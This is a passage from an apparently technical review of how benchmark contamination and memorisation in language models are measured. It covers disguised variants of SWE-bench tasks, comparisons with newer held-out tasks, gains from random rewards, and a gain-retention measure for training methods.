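| The marking requires something the task doesn't state | Mark behaviour, or state every required name |
| The new names are unfamiliar | Measure the drop on unseen tasks, and add a version with meaningful new names |
| The variant is longer | Raise the token limit, or repeat the analysis on tasks where no answer was cut off |
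| The variant is harder, or the rewrite changed the task | Give both versions to models or people who have seen neither |
| The solver must first decode the text | Measure decoding separately, as for ciphers and compressed code |
| The model's results vary by chance | Keep the tasks it failed as well as those it solved, and treat all versions of a task as one cluster |

Bisharat and colleagues tried the version with meaningful names on 77 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 20.0% with meaningful names and 19.7% with random ones. This comparison is of limited use because the answers were marked by name, and a new name is hidden from the model if the description omits it, whether the name is meaningful or random. When its answers were marked by behaviour, on the 61 tasks where this was possible, the model scored 37.7% with meaningful names and 39.0% with random ones. These results show no sign that meaningful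 names helped, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

Answer length could have affected the results of the fine-tuning experiment, because random names break into more tokens and the Qwen copies had to stop after 1,024 tokens. The two copies ran out of space or left the specification unfinished in 16.9% and 13.5% of their answers with the original names, and in 18.7% and 16.9% with the new ones. On the 43 tasks where this never happened, the disguise still lowered scores by 9.8 points (3.7 to 16.3), so answers that ran out of space can't explain the drop. The drop may be larger than the overall 4.9 points because these were the shorter tasks, which the models may have solved more often, leaving more room for scores to fall.

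Difficulty is harder to control when the evaluator can't retrain the model. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination from scores alone, compares the suspect model with a set of reference models on both versions of a benchmark. The reference models are needed because, in the paper's tests, a simple comparison of averages falsely indicated contamination when the original questions were slightly easier than the new ones. If the reference models' scores drop as much as the suspect model's, the new questions are probably harder. The reference models must also be free of contamination, which is difficult to establish for models trained on much of the internet.

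A rewrite can also change the question without anyone noticing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, give the example of "At what age can you vote?", which a language model expanded into a long passage about voting in the United States. The original answer was then wrong, so a model that answered the new question correctly would have lost a point.

Finally, rewording a question sometimes helps a model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model failed the original question and then answered a paraphrase correctly. Memory of the original wording can't explain those successes.

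### When a score survives the disguise

The fine-tuning experiment also shows that memorisation can still raise scores on renamed tasks. After renaming, the Qwen copy that had trained on a task still scored 4.2 points higher than the copy that had not, so more than half of the benefit of exposure remained. Renaming left the structure of each specification unchanged, so a model could recall the structure and fill in the new names. An evaluator who treated the score on renamed tasks as a measure of skill alone would have overestimated both models by about 4 points.

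Sun and colleagues tested many more disguises. They took ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, trained each one on the test questions from five benchmarks, and then tested it on rewritten versions of them. They defined resistance as the share of rewritten questions on which the model's result, right or wrong, was the same before and after this training. A perfect disguise would score 1, because training on the original questions would not change any of the results.

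They also measured fidelity, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model got the same result with the original and the rewritten version. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, heavy contamination gave these averages:

| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
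| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.889 |

Typing errors and synonyms gave almost no protection against memorisation. Combining six changes helped a little, but it altered an uncontaminated model's results on nearly a third of the questions. None of the 16 rewrites meant to preserve the meaning gave significantly more protection on every benchmark than leaving the questions alone.

How well a disguise worked also depended on the benchmark. Translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959 on RepliQA, which asks about invented people and events, but only from 0.737 to 0.750 on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. One plausible reason is that a model can memorise how to solve a maths problem and use the method in any language, while an invented fact is easier to recall in the words the model learned it in.

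Training data may also contain reworded versions of test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for tasks equivalent to benchmark questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The standard filters, most of which look for matching text, would together have removed less than 1% of these question-task pairs. A model trained on such rewordings does not rely particularly on the benchmark's own wording, so another rewording may not lower its score.

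The same study shows how comparing seen and unseen tasks can miss contamination. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on the original questions rose by about 20 points in both halves, including the one it had never seen in any form. Training on texts that were merely similar to the questions had almost no effect, so the model seems to have learned something specific to the benchmark. An evaluator who used the unseen half as a control would have found no difference, even though contamination had raised the scores on both halves.

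## What do tasks newer than the model add?

Tasks created after a model's release are a safer control than the unseen half of a benchmark, because a model cannot have been trained on a bug that nobody had reported yet. Tasks known to be absent from the training data are called held-out tasks. An evaluator can compare how much disguising the tasks lowers the model's score on old public tasks and on held-out ones, as the fine-tuning experiment in *ALIAS* did with seen and unseen tasks. If the score drops only on the old tasks, this suggests that the model was relying on familiarity with them.

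Chen and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026 with SchrodingerRepo, their system for disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified.

### What models knew before they saw the code

The researchers first tested how much the models could recall without access to the repository. They gave a model a task's ID and a few fragments of the bug report. Human judges compared its answer with the real repair, looking for specific details that the prompt had not supplied. The judges then either stopped or revealed another fragment and asked again. They found signs of recall in more than 65% of the tasks. The method's weakness is that a good programmer can sometimes guess which file a bug is in. Running the same test on tasks newer than the models would have shown how often models guess correctly.

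Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, included such a comparison. They gave two Claude models a bug report and asked which files the repair would change, a test similar to one introduced in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They used SWE-bench Verified, five other popular Python projects from a collection called BeetleBox, and recent bugs from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as percentages of bugs, were:

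| Information given | Files named correctly | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, Jan 2025 | SWE-rebench, Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | All | 65.0 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 |
| Bug report only | At least one | 72.8 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 34.0 |
| Report and list of files | All | 76.0 | 21.0 | 43.1 | 28.0 |
| Report and list of files | At least one | 83.6 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 74.0 |

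The large gap in the top row may not all be due to recall, because naming every file is harder when a repair changes several, and the benchmarks may differ in how often that happens. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still about 38 points. In the last row, the gap disappears for the January bugs, on which the model did slightly better than on SWE-bench Verified. So the model's advantage seems to have come largely from knowing which files exist, which it could have learned from the projects themselves without seeing the benchmark's bugs.

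OpenAI's evidence is harder to explain by guessing. The company gave GPT-5 each task's description, repair and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw details out of another model. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment from the original code word for word. These examples establish that recall happened, but not how much it raised the scores, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected.

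### All four disguises together

SchrodingerRepo combines the rewording, renaming, reordering and rewriting described earlier. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered and rewrote only the files that the real repair changes. They made three disguised versions of every task and averaged the results:

| Model | Original (% solved) | Disguised (% solved) | Share of successes lost | Extra actions | Extra input tokens |
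|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 19% | 62% | 161% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 24% | 76% | 255% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 8% | 116% | 254% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 25% | 81% | 136% |

The drops range from 6.0 to 14.4 points. For the three models tested on each disguise separately, renaming alone lowered scores by at least 6.0 points, and no other disguise lowered them by more than 3.4. Rewording the report made no difference to two of the three models. Renaming also caused most of the extra work, which is consistent with the Django bug that took 217 actions instead of 37.

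Gemini's drop was the largest, but its result comes from only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Chen and colleagues did not run Gemini on the other 200 tasks, so their result can't show whether more recall leads to a larger drop. *ALIAS* included a comparison of this kind for Claude Opus 4.8 and found no such pattern.

The disguise also affected a different kind of task, answering 144 questions about how three other repositories work. GPT-5.4-mini's average mark fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only about half a point but used 43% more actions.

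### What 110 new tasks can rule out

Chen and colleagues then disguised 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. They concluded that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder, and that the drop on SWE-bench Verified therefore comes from the loss of familiar cues.

The sample is too small for such a firm conclusion. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

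√(2 × 0.173 × 0.827 / 110) = 0.051,

or 5.1 points. The 95% range for the drop would therefore run from about −10 to +10 points.

The control can rule out a drop of 11.2 points, which is what GPT-5.4-mini lost on the old tasks. But the model scored much lower on the new tasks even before they were disguised, so it had fewer successes to lose. On the old tasks, it lost 24% of its successes. Losing the same share of its 19 successes on the new tasks would mean losing four or five, a drop of 4.1 points, which is well within the range that the control can't rule out. The disguise could therefore have done proportionally as much damage on the new tasks without this test detecting it.

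Matching each task with its own disguised version would narrow the range, but how much depends on whether the model solved the same 19 tasks both times, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If five tasks went from solved to failed and five went the other way, the range would be 5.6 points in either direction, still wide enough to include a 4.1-point drop. If the model solved exactly the same 19 tasks, the evidence against a drop would be much stronger, because with a 24% risk of losing each one, the chance of losing none would be below 1%.

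A larger sample would settle the matter, but new tasks accumulate slowly. If a tenth of tasks changed result when disguised, an evaluator would need about 460 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.1-point drop. One monthly window on SWE-rebench (2026) contained 57 tasks, and the split that Chen and colleagues used had 110. At 57 to 110 tasks a month, collecting 460 would take four to eight months, and most developers release a newer model within that time.

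The cost figures are more informative than the solve rates, because every attempt contributes to them, including the failures. These are GPT-5.4-mini's averages per task:

| | Old, original | Old, disguised | New, original | New, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 11.3 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Input tokens | 65,905 | 234,216 | 143,626 | 175,232 |

The disguise more than tripled the number of input tokens on the old tasks but added only 22% on the new ones. Without the disguise, the agent used fewer than half as many tokens on old tasks as on new ones, which suggests that it had already learned where to look. The disguise removed that advantage, which the agent mostly lacked on the new tasks. Token use still rose a little on the new tasks, so the disguise itself also adds some work.

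Familiarity with the projects could produce this pattern even if the model doesn't remember the bugs. SWE-bench draws on 12 well-known repositories, and Chen and colleagues saw larger cost increases in repositories that were old and widely used. Size is another possible cause, because an agent may rely more on names to navigate a large project, even if it has never seen the code. SWE-rebench spreads its tasks more widely, with the 57 in that monthly window coming from 46 repositories.

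A better comparison would use old and new bugs from the same project. SWE-rebench has included recent bugs from SymPy, a mathematics library that is also in SWE-bench. If a disguise hurt performance equally on old and new SymPy bugs, the cause would more likely be the model's knowledge of SymPy, or the difficulty of working with strange names in such a large project, than memory of particular repairs. Chen and colleagues tested only one model on new tasks, so it is unknown whether the result holds for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which reacted to the disguise quite differently.

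### Newer tasks differ in more than their date

Many evaluators compare scores on old and new tasks instead of disguising the tasks. This takes less work, but differences in difficulty or subject matter can then be mistaken for memorisation. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests predictions about biological screening experiments, found that models did worse on recent experiments. For Gemini 3 Pro, the number of citations explained most of the apparent effect of date. This fits the memorisation explanation, because a model is more likely to have read about a highly cited experiment. But experiments may also attract citations because their results are clear, which could make them easier to predict.

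A cutoff date also becomes outdated as newer models are released. As a sensitivity check, *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) divides 1,000 data-science tasks by whether the underlying question was posted before or after June 2024. GPT-5.4 scored 67.6% on the older tasks and 60.4% on the newer ones, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.1% and 63.5%. With only 96 newer tasks, either difference could be due to chance. Both models also came out in 2026, so they could easily have trained on questions from late 2024.

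Scores on small sets of new tasks can look more precise than they are. SWE-rebench reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the 57 tasks, with a standard error of 0.66 points. That standard error measures how much the score varied between repeated runs on the same tasks. The uncertainty from having only 57 tasks is about 6 points.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked for clean tasks in the old benchmarks instead. They reasoned that a model trained on a recent copy of a repository has seen every repair still present in that copy, so they kept only tasks whose repair had disappeared from the code by the model's cutoff date, for instance because someone had rewritten that part. For the top agent on SWE-bench Verified, this left 174 of 500 tasks, and its score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. The top ten agents' scores fell by 5% to 12% in relative terms.

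On tasks that take a human one to four hours, the relative falls exceeded 20%, but they are based on very few tasks. The top agent solved 10 of the 17 tasks the filter removed and 9 of the 25 it kept, a difference that could well be due to chance. The remaining tasks may not be free of memorised answers either, since older copies of the code still contain the repairs. They are also not a random selection, because they involve code that developers keep rewriting, which may be harder to work on.

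Another option is to write new tasks and keep them private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) consists of 100 tasks written by experts, of which 76 are private. Its developers compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to catch close matches. Private tasks can stay unseen for longer than public ones if nobody leaks them. They would also make a good control for disguises, because an evaluator could reuse them with each new model.

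### Comparing with an older model

Researchers can also test a copy of the model from before it trained on the task, instead of finding a task newer than the model. Meeus and colleagues did this in their study of functions that a model reproduces in different words.

Their results on exact copying show why the earlier copy of the model is necessary. Given the opening of Python functions from one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word. The copy saved before that stage of training already reproduced 1.2%. Someone auditing only the final model would have attributed the full 1.6% to the later training, four times the actual increase of 0.4 percentage points. The earlier copy may have been trained on similar code, or the functions may have been predictable.

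A check for similar text would have missed more than 90% of the functions that the researchers flagged by running the code. The larger OLMo model memorised 20% to 70% more of these functions than the 7-billion-parameter version. Functions with many close equivalents in the training data were more likely to be flagged, which suggests that a model can memorise behaviour from several differently worded copies. A disguise that changes only names would probably not stop this kind of recall.

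The method needs a copy of the model saved at the right moment, and few developers publish one. Outside evaluators can't use the method on GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Opus 4.8. Even for OLMo 3, some of the code had appeared in earlier training, so the "before" copy was partly exposed.

### Molecules with hidden names and altered values

In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) combined a direct test for recall with new data and a disguise. They asked nine models from 2025 to predict molecular properties, such as solubility in water, from a line of text that encodes each molecule's structure. Three public datasets were old enough for the models to have seen them.

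The researchers looked at individual digits. If a model is only estimating a value and gets the first two digits right, it has about a one in ten chance of also getting the third. If it has memorised the value, the third digit will almost always be right too. They tested this on the old datasets, on measurements of antiviral drugs that the models could not have seen, and on well-known values that they almost certainly had:

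| Values | Right to three digits (%) | Right to three digits, among those right to two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility (old) | 0.33 | 12.2 |
| Lipophilicity (old) | 0.33 | 11.0 |
| Atomisation energy (old) | 0.16 | 7.6 |
| Antiviral potency (new) | 0.13 | 11.3 |
| Boiling points from Wikipedia | 16–78 | 83.8 |
| Standard atomic weights | 95–100 | 97.7 |

The old datasets look like the new one and nothing like the memorised values. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting the old datasets, although they may have remembered rough values.

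The disguise had six levels. The prompt named the property, called it just a "molecular property", or called it a "sample property" and replaced every symbol in the structure text with another. At each of these three stages, the models saw either the original values or values turned upside down and stretched to a scale from 0 to 100:

new value = 100 × (highest − value) / (highest − lowest).

For example, if solubilities ran from −10 to 2, a value of −1 would become 25. The models received up to 1,000 examples on the new scale, and the researchers converted the predictions back before scoring them.

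With 1,000 examples, the full disguise barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of solubility, lowering their correlation with the true values from 0.96 to 0.92. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Busch and colleagues suggest in their advice on benchmarks that such a collapse indicates contamination or shallow shortcuts. Their own digit test suggests another explanation, since it found no recall of exact lipophilicity values. The full disguise also hides the chemistry, so a model can no longer use its knowledge of molecules, which is part of the skill.

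The disguise sometimes helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation for atomisation energy, the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms, rose from about 0.06 to 0.44 under the full disguise. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on misleading information about this property and did better once it stopped.

They also applied the disguise to the memorised values to test whether it blocks recall. Neither hiding the property's name nor changing the scale was enough on its own, because the stronger models worked out the property and inferred the new scale from the examples. Doing both removed much of the recall, but recall fell to chance only when they also disguised the structure text. Few studies of disguised tasks include such a check, and without it an evaluator can't tell whether a model kept its score because of skill or because the disguise failed.

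### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, and urged other developers to stop too. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It found the flawed tests and the signs of contamination described earlier.

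Scores kept rising anyway, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That leaves 15 failures in 500 tasks. OpenAI had judged 82 of the tasks so flawed that even the best model or programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible. If Vals AI used the original tests, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of those 82. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model recalled details that the bug reports leave out, whether it guessed them from each project's conventions, or whether OpenAI's audit was too strict.

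OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that had reproduced a complete repair. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

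*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or removed 480 of those tasks. It also stops agents from looking up the published fixes during a test, but models could still have memorised them, because the tasks and their fixes are older than the models.

### Problems that nobody has solved

An evaluator could also test models on unsolved problems, which have no published answer to memorise. A model that proved a new theorem couldn't have recalled the proof, though it might well have built on techniques it had read about. But the same model could still repeat a published bug repair, so the proof wouldn't show how much of any benchmark score comes from memory.

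## Does the gain from a training method survive when the tasks are disguised?

Developers who train a model with a new method usually report how much the model's benchmark score rose. The training may have improved a skill, but it may also have taught the model particular tasks or made it better at recalling tasks it had already memorised. To tell these apart, an evaluator can test the model before and after the training, each time on both the original tasks and disguised variants of them.

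### Comparing two gains

Gain retention is the improvement on the variants divided by the improvement on the originals. Suppose training has these effects on a model:

| | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Variants | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Drop (points) | 5 | 10 | |

Training raises the score by 20 points on the original tasks and 15 points on the variants, so gain retention is 15/20, or 75%. The drop from originals to variants grows from 5 points before training to 10 after, which equals the 5-point difference between the two gains. This is another difference-in-differences design, with the untrained model as the control.

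Memorisation may not explain all of the missing quarter of the gain. The untrained model lost one in eight of its successes when the tasks were disguised. If the trained model also lost one in eight, training would raise the score on the variants to 52.5%, and gain retention would be 87.5% with no memorisation. An evaluator should therefore compare gain retention with the ratio of the two scores before training, here 35/40 or 87.5%, as well as with 100%.

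A ratio of two differences is also very imprecise. If all four scores were independent, the rough 95% range for this example with 200 tasks would be 15% to 135%. Testing the same task families before and after training usually narrows the range. The evaluator can estimate the range by resampling whole families, as with the maths templates.

Even a precise figure for how much of a gain survives is not enough to tell skill from memorisation, because memorised gains can survive too. In the *ALIAS* experiment, about 55% of the gain from training on the test tasks themselves remained after renaming.

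### Ceilings, floors and practice

If a model scores 90% on the originals before training and 98% afterwards, it gains only 8 points because only 10 were available. On harder variants it might go from 60% to 80%. Gain retention would then be 250%, even though the training didn't help more with disguised tasks in any useful sense. A floor has the opposite effect. If the variants are so hard that the model solves none of them before or after training, gain retention is zero whatever the model learned.

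Both problems occur in practice. Yang and colleagues compared EXVERUS, their system for writing proofs about programs, with two other methods. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three methods solved 95.5% of the tasks in one benchmark. With DeepSeek-V3.1, all three solved 3 of the 28 tasks (10.7%) in another. Neither result shows whether one method is better, and gain retention is undefined when the gain on the original tasks is zero.

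Practice with a disguise is harder to notice. Developers sometimes add renamed or reworded tasks to the training data so that the model will rely less on surface details. If an evaluator then tests the model with similar changes, the gain on the variants includes whatever the model learned about coping with them. Imagine a model that trained on some renamed programs:

| | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Gain retention |
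|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 40 | 60 | 20 | – |
| Renamed (practised) | 30 | 52 | 22 | 110% |
| Rewritten implementation (not practised) | 32 | 41 | 9 | 45% |

Part of the excellent result for renaming comes from the model getting used to strange names. The last row is the better test of whether the skill has become less dependent on familiar code. Evaluators need to keep a kind of disguise out of training, as well as a set of tasks.

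### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers reported that a model could improve at maths even when its training rewards had nothing to do with maths. The usual method gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, reports that this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and most of the benefit disappeared on the 2025 edition of the AIME competition.

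Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the problems before. To check, they gave models the beginning of each problem and let them continue. One problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word (whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question. With the first 60% of each problem, the results were:

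| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: rest reproduced exactly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: correct answer given | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The newer problems are an important control because some endings are easy to guess. Qwen could complete older problems but not those published after its release, which is strong evidence of contamination.

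Qwen had memorised much of the benchmark, but this doesn't prove that random rewards worked by bringing out those memories. Wu and colleagues found a simpler cause for part of the gain. The base model had never trained on conversations, and it did much worse with the chat format used in the tests. During training, it learned to cope with the format, and its score rose towards what it could already achieve without it. In a before-and-after comparison, the first score should therefore come from the prompt that suits the untrained model best. Otherwise, the measured gain will include the model's recovery from a poorly suited prompt.

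They also suggest how random rewards could favour memorised answers. The training method they used has the model write several answers to each problem, then makes tokens in the better-rewarded answers more likely and tokens in the others less likely. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down. But once the probability has moved 20% from its starting value, the method no longer applies pushes that would take it further, though it still applies pushes back. A token that starts at 50% therefore tends to stay between 40% and 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can't reach, so only the lower limit has any effect, and on balance the probability rises. If memorised answers already have high probabilities, the training makes them even more likely.

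To see what happens without memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have long decimals, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (A tiny constant in the second denominator prevents division by zero.) An answer of 99.5 when the correct one is 100 earns about 0.75.

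With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on the five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength at maths, explains the gains on MATH-500. Ruling out Qwen's strength at maths goes too far, because the new problems are not variants of the old ones. They test long calculations, while MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and probability, and the reward for correct answers was also different. A reward that helps with one kind of problem might fail with another for many reasons besides contamination. A closer test would use new versions of the same 500 problems that need the same methods, like the "simple" versions in *MATH-Perturb*.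 If random rewards only help the model recall memorised answers, their gain should mostly vanish on those versions, while more of the gain from correct rewards should remain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen-Math family, with stronger models more likely to benefit, and concluded that contamination doesn't explain the improvement. It also argues that the effect of the 20% limits is too weak to teach a model anything useful. A third possible explanation is that random rewards encourage Qwen to reason in the style of computer code, which already helped it with maths. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, limits and models.

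Whichever explanation is right, random rewards are a useful control. If training with random rewards raises a score by 21.4 points and training with correct rewards raises it by 29.1, only 7.7 points can be credited to the information in the rewards. Developers who test a new training method on an old benchmark could run the same comparison before they disguise any tasks.

### When training produces memory and skill together

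A gain on entirely new tasks is better evidence of a skill than a gain that survives a disguise. Xie and colleagues could measure both, because their program generates knights-and-knaves puzzles, solves them and makes slightly altered copies. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 puzzles of most sizes and then tested six kinds of change. Two of them replaced all or part of a character's statement, which changed the answer. The other four changed only the wording:

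- uncommon names for the characters;
- other names for the two roles;
- a different order of statements;
- swapped definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

The fine-tuned models generally handled new wording better than new statements, so much of what they had learned didn't depend on the exact text. Swapped definitions were an exception, reducing accuracy to almost zero. A model that has learned from many stories that knights are honourable may overlook the new definition. That is a failure to follow the puzzle's rules, and it would occur even if the model had memorised none of the training puzzles.

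For the hardest puzzles, Xie and colleagues' memorisation score is closely related to gain retention. An untrained model solves almost none of the eight-character puzzles, so its gain from training nearly equals its final score. The share of the gain that survives a change is then close to the consistency in their formula. Their score of about 0.5 on those training puzzles therefore means a large part of the gain disappeared when the puzzles changed slightly.

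The same kind of training nevertheless taught the models to solve puzzles they had never seen. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-character puzzles and their answers, without any reasoning. It then solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none. Guessing every role would succeed once in 256 attempts. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of this size, so the model can't have memorised the ones in the test.

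Xie and colleagues also trained models on answers they had made wrong by switching the role of at least one character. Llama3-8B improved at new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong, presumably because most of the answers still had some of the roles right. GPT-4o-mini didn't, but it did improve when no more than half of the answers were wrong. Like the results with random rewards, these results are a reason not to assume that a gain came from the information the training was supposed to provide. But recall can't explain Llama3-8B's gain, because the answers it had memorised were wrong.

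Too much training can make a model more fragile without lowering its benchmark score. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems and compared the copy saved after three passes through the data with the one saved after ten:

| Test (% correct) | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
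| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K with an added opening line | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Six other benchmarks, average | 60.2 | 58.1 |

The researchers tried four harmless opening lines, such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together and find a clear solution." With every line, the copy of the model from the tenth pass did worse than the copy from the third. Between those passes, the score rose by 0.8 points on the original GSM8K questions but fell by 1.7 on the changed versions, so a developer who chose between the two copies by their GSM8K scores would pick the more fragile one. Dividing the change on the changed versions by the gain on the originals gives a gain retention of about −210%. That ratio means very little, so an evaluator should always report the two gains alongside it.

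A second measure, perplexity, gave an earlier warning. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood that De Koning and colleagues used to measure how predictable code was. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Ruan and colleagues measured perplexity on the worked solutions to the test questions and found that it was about four and a half times as high after ten passes as after three. The model's answers were just as accurate, but it gave much lower probabilities to other valid ways of writing the solutions. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and science questions. However, the losses in accuracy are small and come from one pair of saved copies, and the later copy did better on one of the six other benchmarks.

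### Learning the parts or the whole

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied how the choice of training affects what carries over. They wrote biographies of fictional people, so a model could not have seen the facts beforehand. They trained the model on some of these facts and gave others only in the prompt. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall from training who the partner is and what they do.

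They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on such combined questions. Another copy practised the two parts separately, with some questions answered from memory and others from the prompt. Both then took the same test of combined questions:

| Test questions | Trained on combined questions (% correct) | Trained on the parts (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar chain of relationships, new people | 90.3 | 35.2 |
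| New chain of familiar relationships | 76.3 | 28.2 |
| Chain with a relationship absent from the training questions | 18.4 | 24.1 |

Training on combined questions gave an advantage of 55 points on familiar chains. About 87% of that advantage remained when the chain was new but its links were familiar. When a link was new, the advantage disappeared and the copy that had practised only the parts did better. Cheng and colleagues call this rote memorisation, but the model can't have been repeating stored answers, because even the familiar chains involved new people. It seems to have memorised patterns of relationships, which helped only when the test questions were similar to those patterns.

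The researchers then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning on combined questions. The copy that had first practised the parts improved greatly, including on unfamiliar relationships, while the other copy gained almost nothing. When the other copy had seen enough combined questions in the first stage, it stayed slightly ahead on familiar chains but still failed on unfamiliar ones. In that case, an evaluator who tested only familiar chains would have preferred the wrong training method.

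This test goes further than a disguise because it uses unfamiliar relationships. A renamed chain has the same links, so a model that had memorised the pattern could still follow it. Gain retention under renaming might therefore have been high even for a method whose benefit disappeared on unfamiliar relationships. The result comes from a very small model, so larger ones may need less practice with the parts.

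### A better method or an easier set of variants

The comparison also works for methods such as EXVERUS, which add a procedure around the model without changing it. When the proof checker Verus rejects a proof, the error message often gives little information about the cause. EXVERUS has the model write a small program that searches for a counterexample, a set of concrete values for which the proof fails. It then has the model propose several repairs and prioritises those that rule out these values.

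In one task, a proof included the claim that a running sum never exceeded the loop counter i. Verus reported only that the claim was false before the loop began. EXVERUS found the case i = 0 with a sum of 1, which is possible because the program hasn't yet reset the sum. In the repaired proof, the claim applied only for i > 0.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 146 ordinary proof tasks and the 266 disguised ones. The simplest alternative was to show the model its failed proof and the error message and let it try again. For three of the five models, the results were:

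| Model | Original tasks, retrying (%) | Original tasks, EXVERUS (%) | Disguised tasks, retrying (%) | Disguised tasks, EXVERUS (%) | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 61.3 | 81.6 | 175% |
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.6 | 41.0 | 151% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 79% |

EXVERUS kept its advantage on the disguised tasks, which makes sense because a counterexample comes from the current program rather than a remembered proof. But the percentages in the last column aren't reliable. Two of the three models did better on the disguised tasks than on the originals even when they only retried, so the disguised set was probably easier in other ways. It included only tasks with a working proof, and some originals supplied several variants while others may have supplied none. The researchers would have to compare each variant with its own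 original to get a fair figure.

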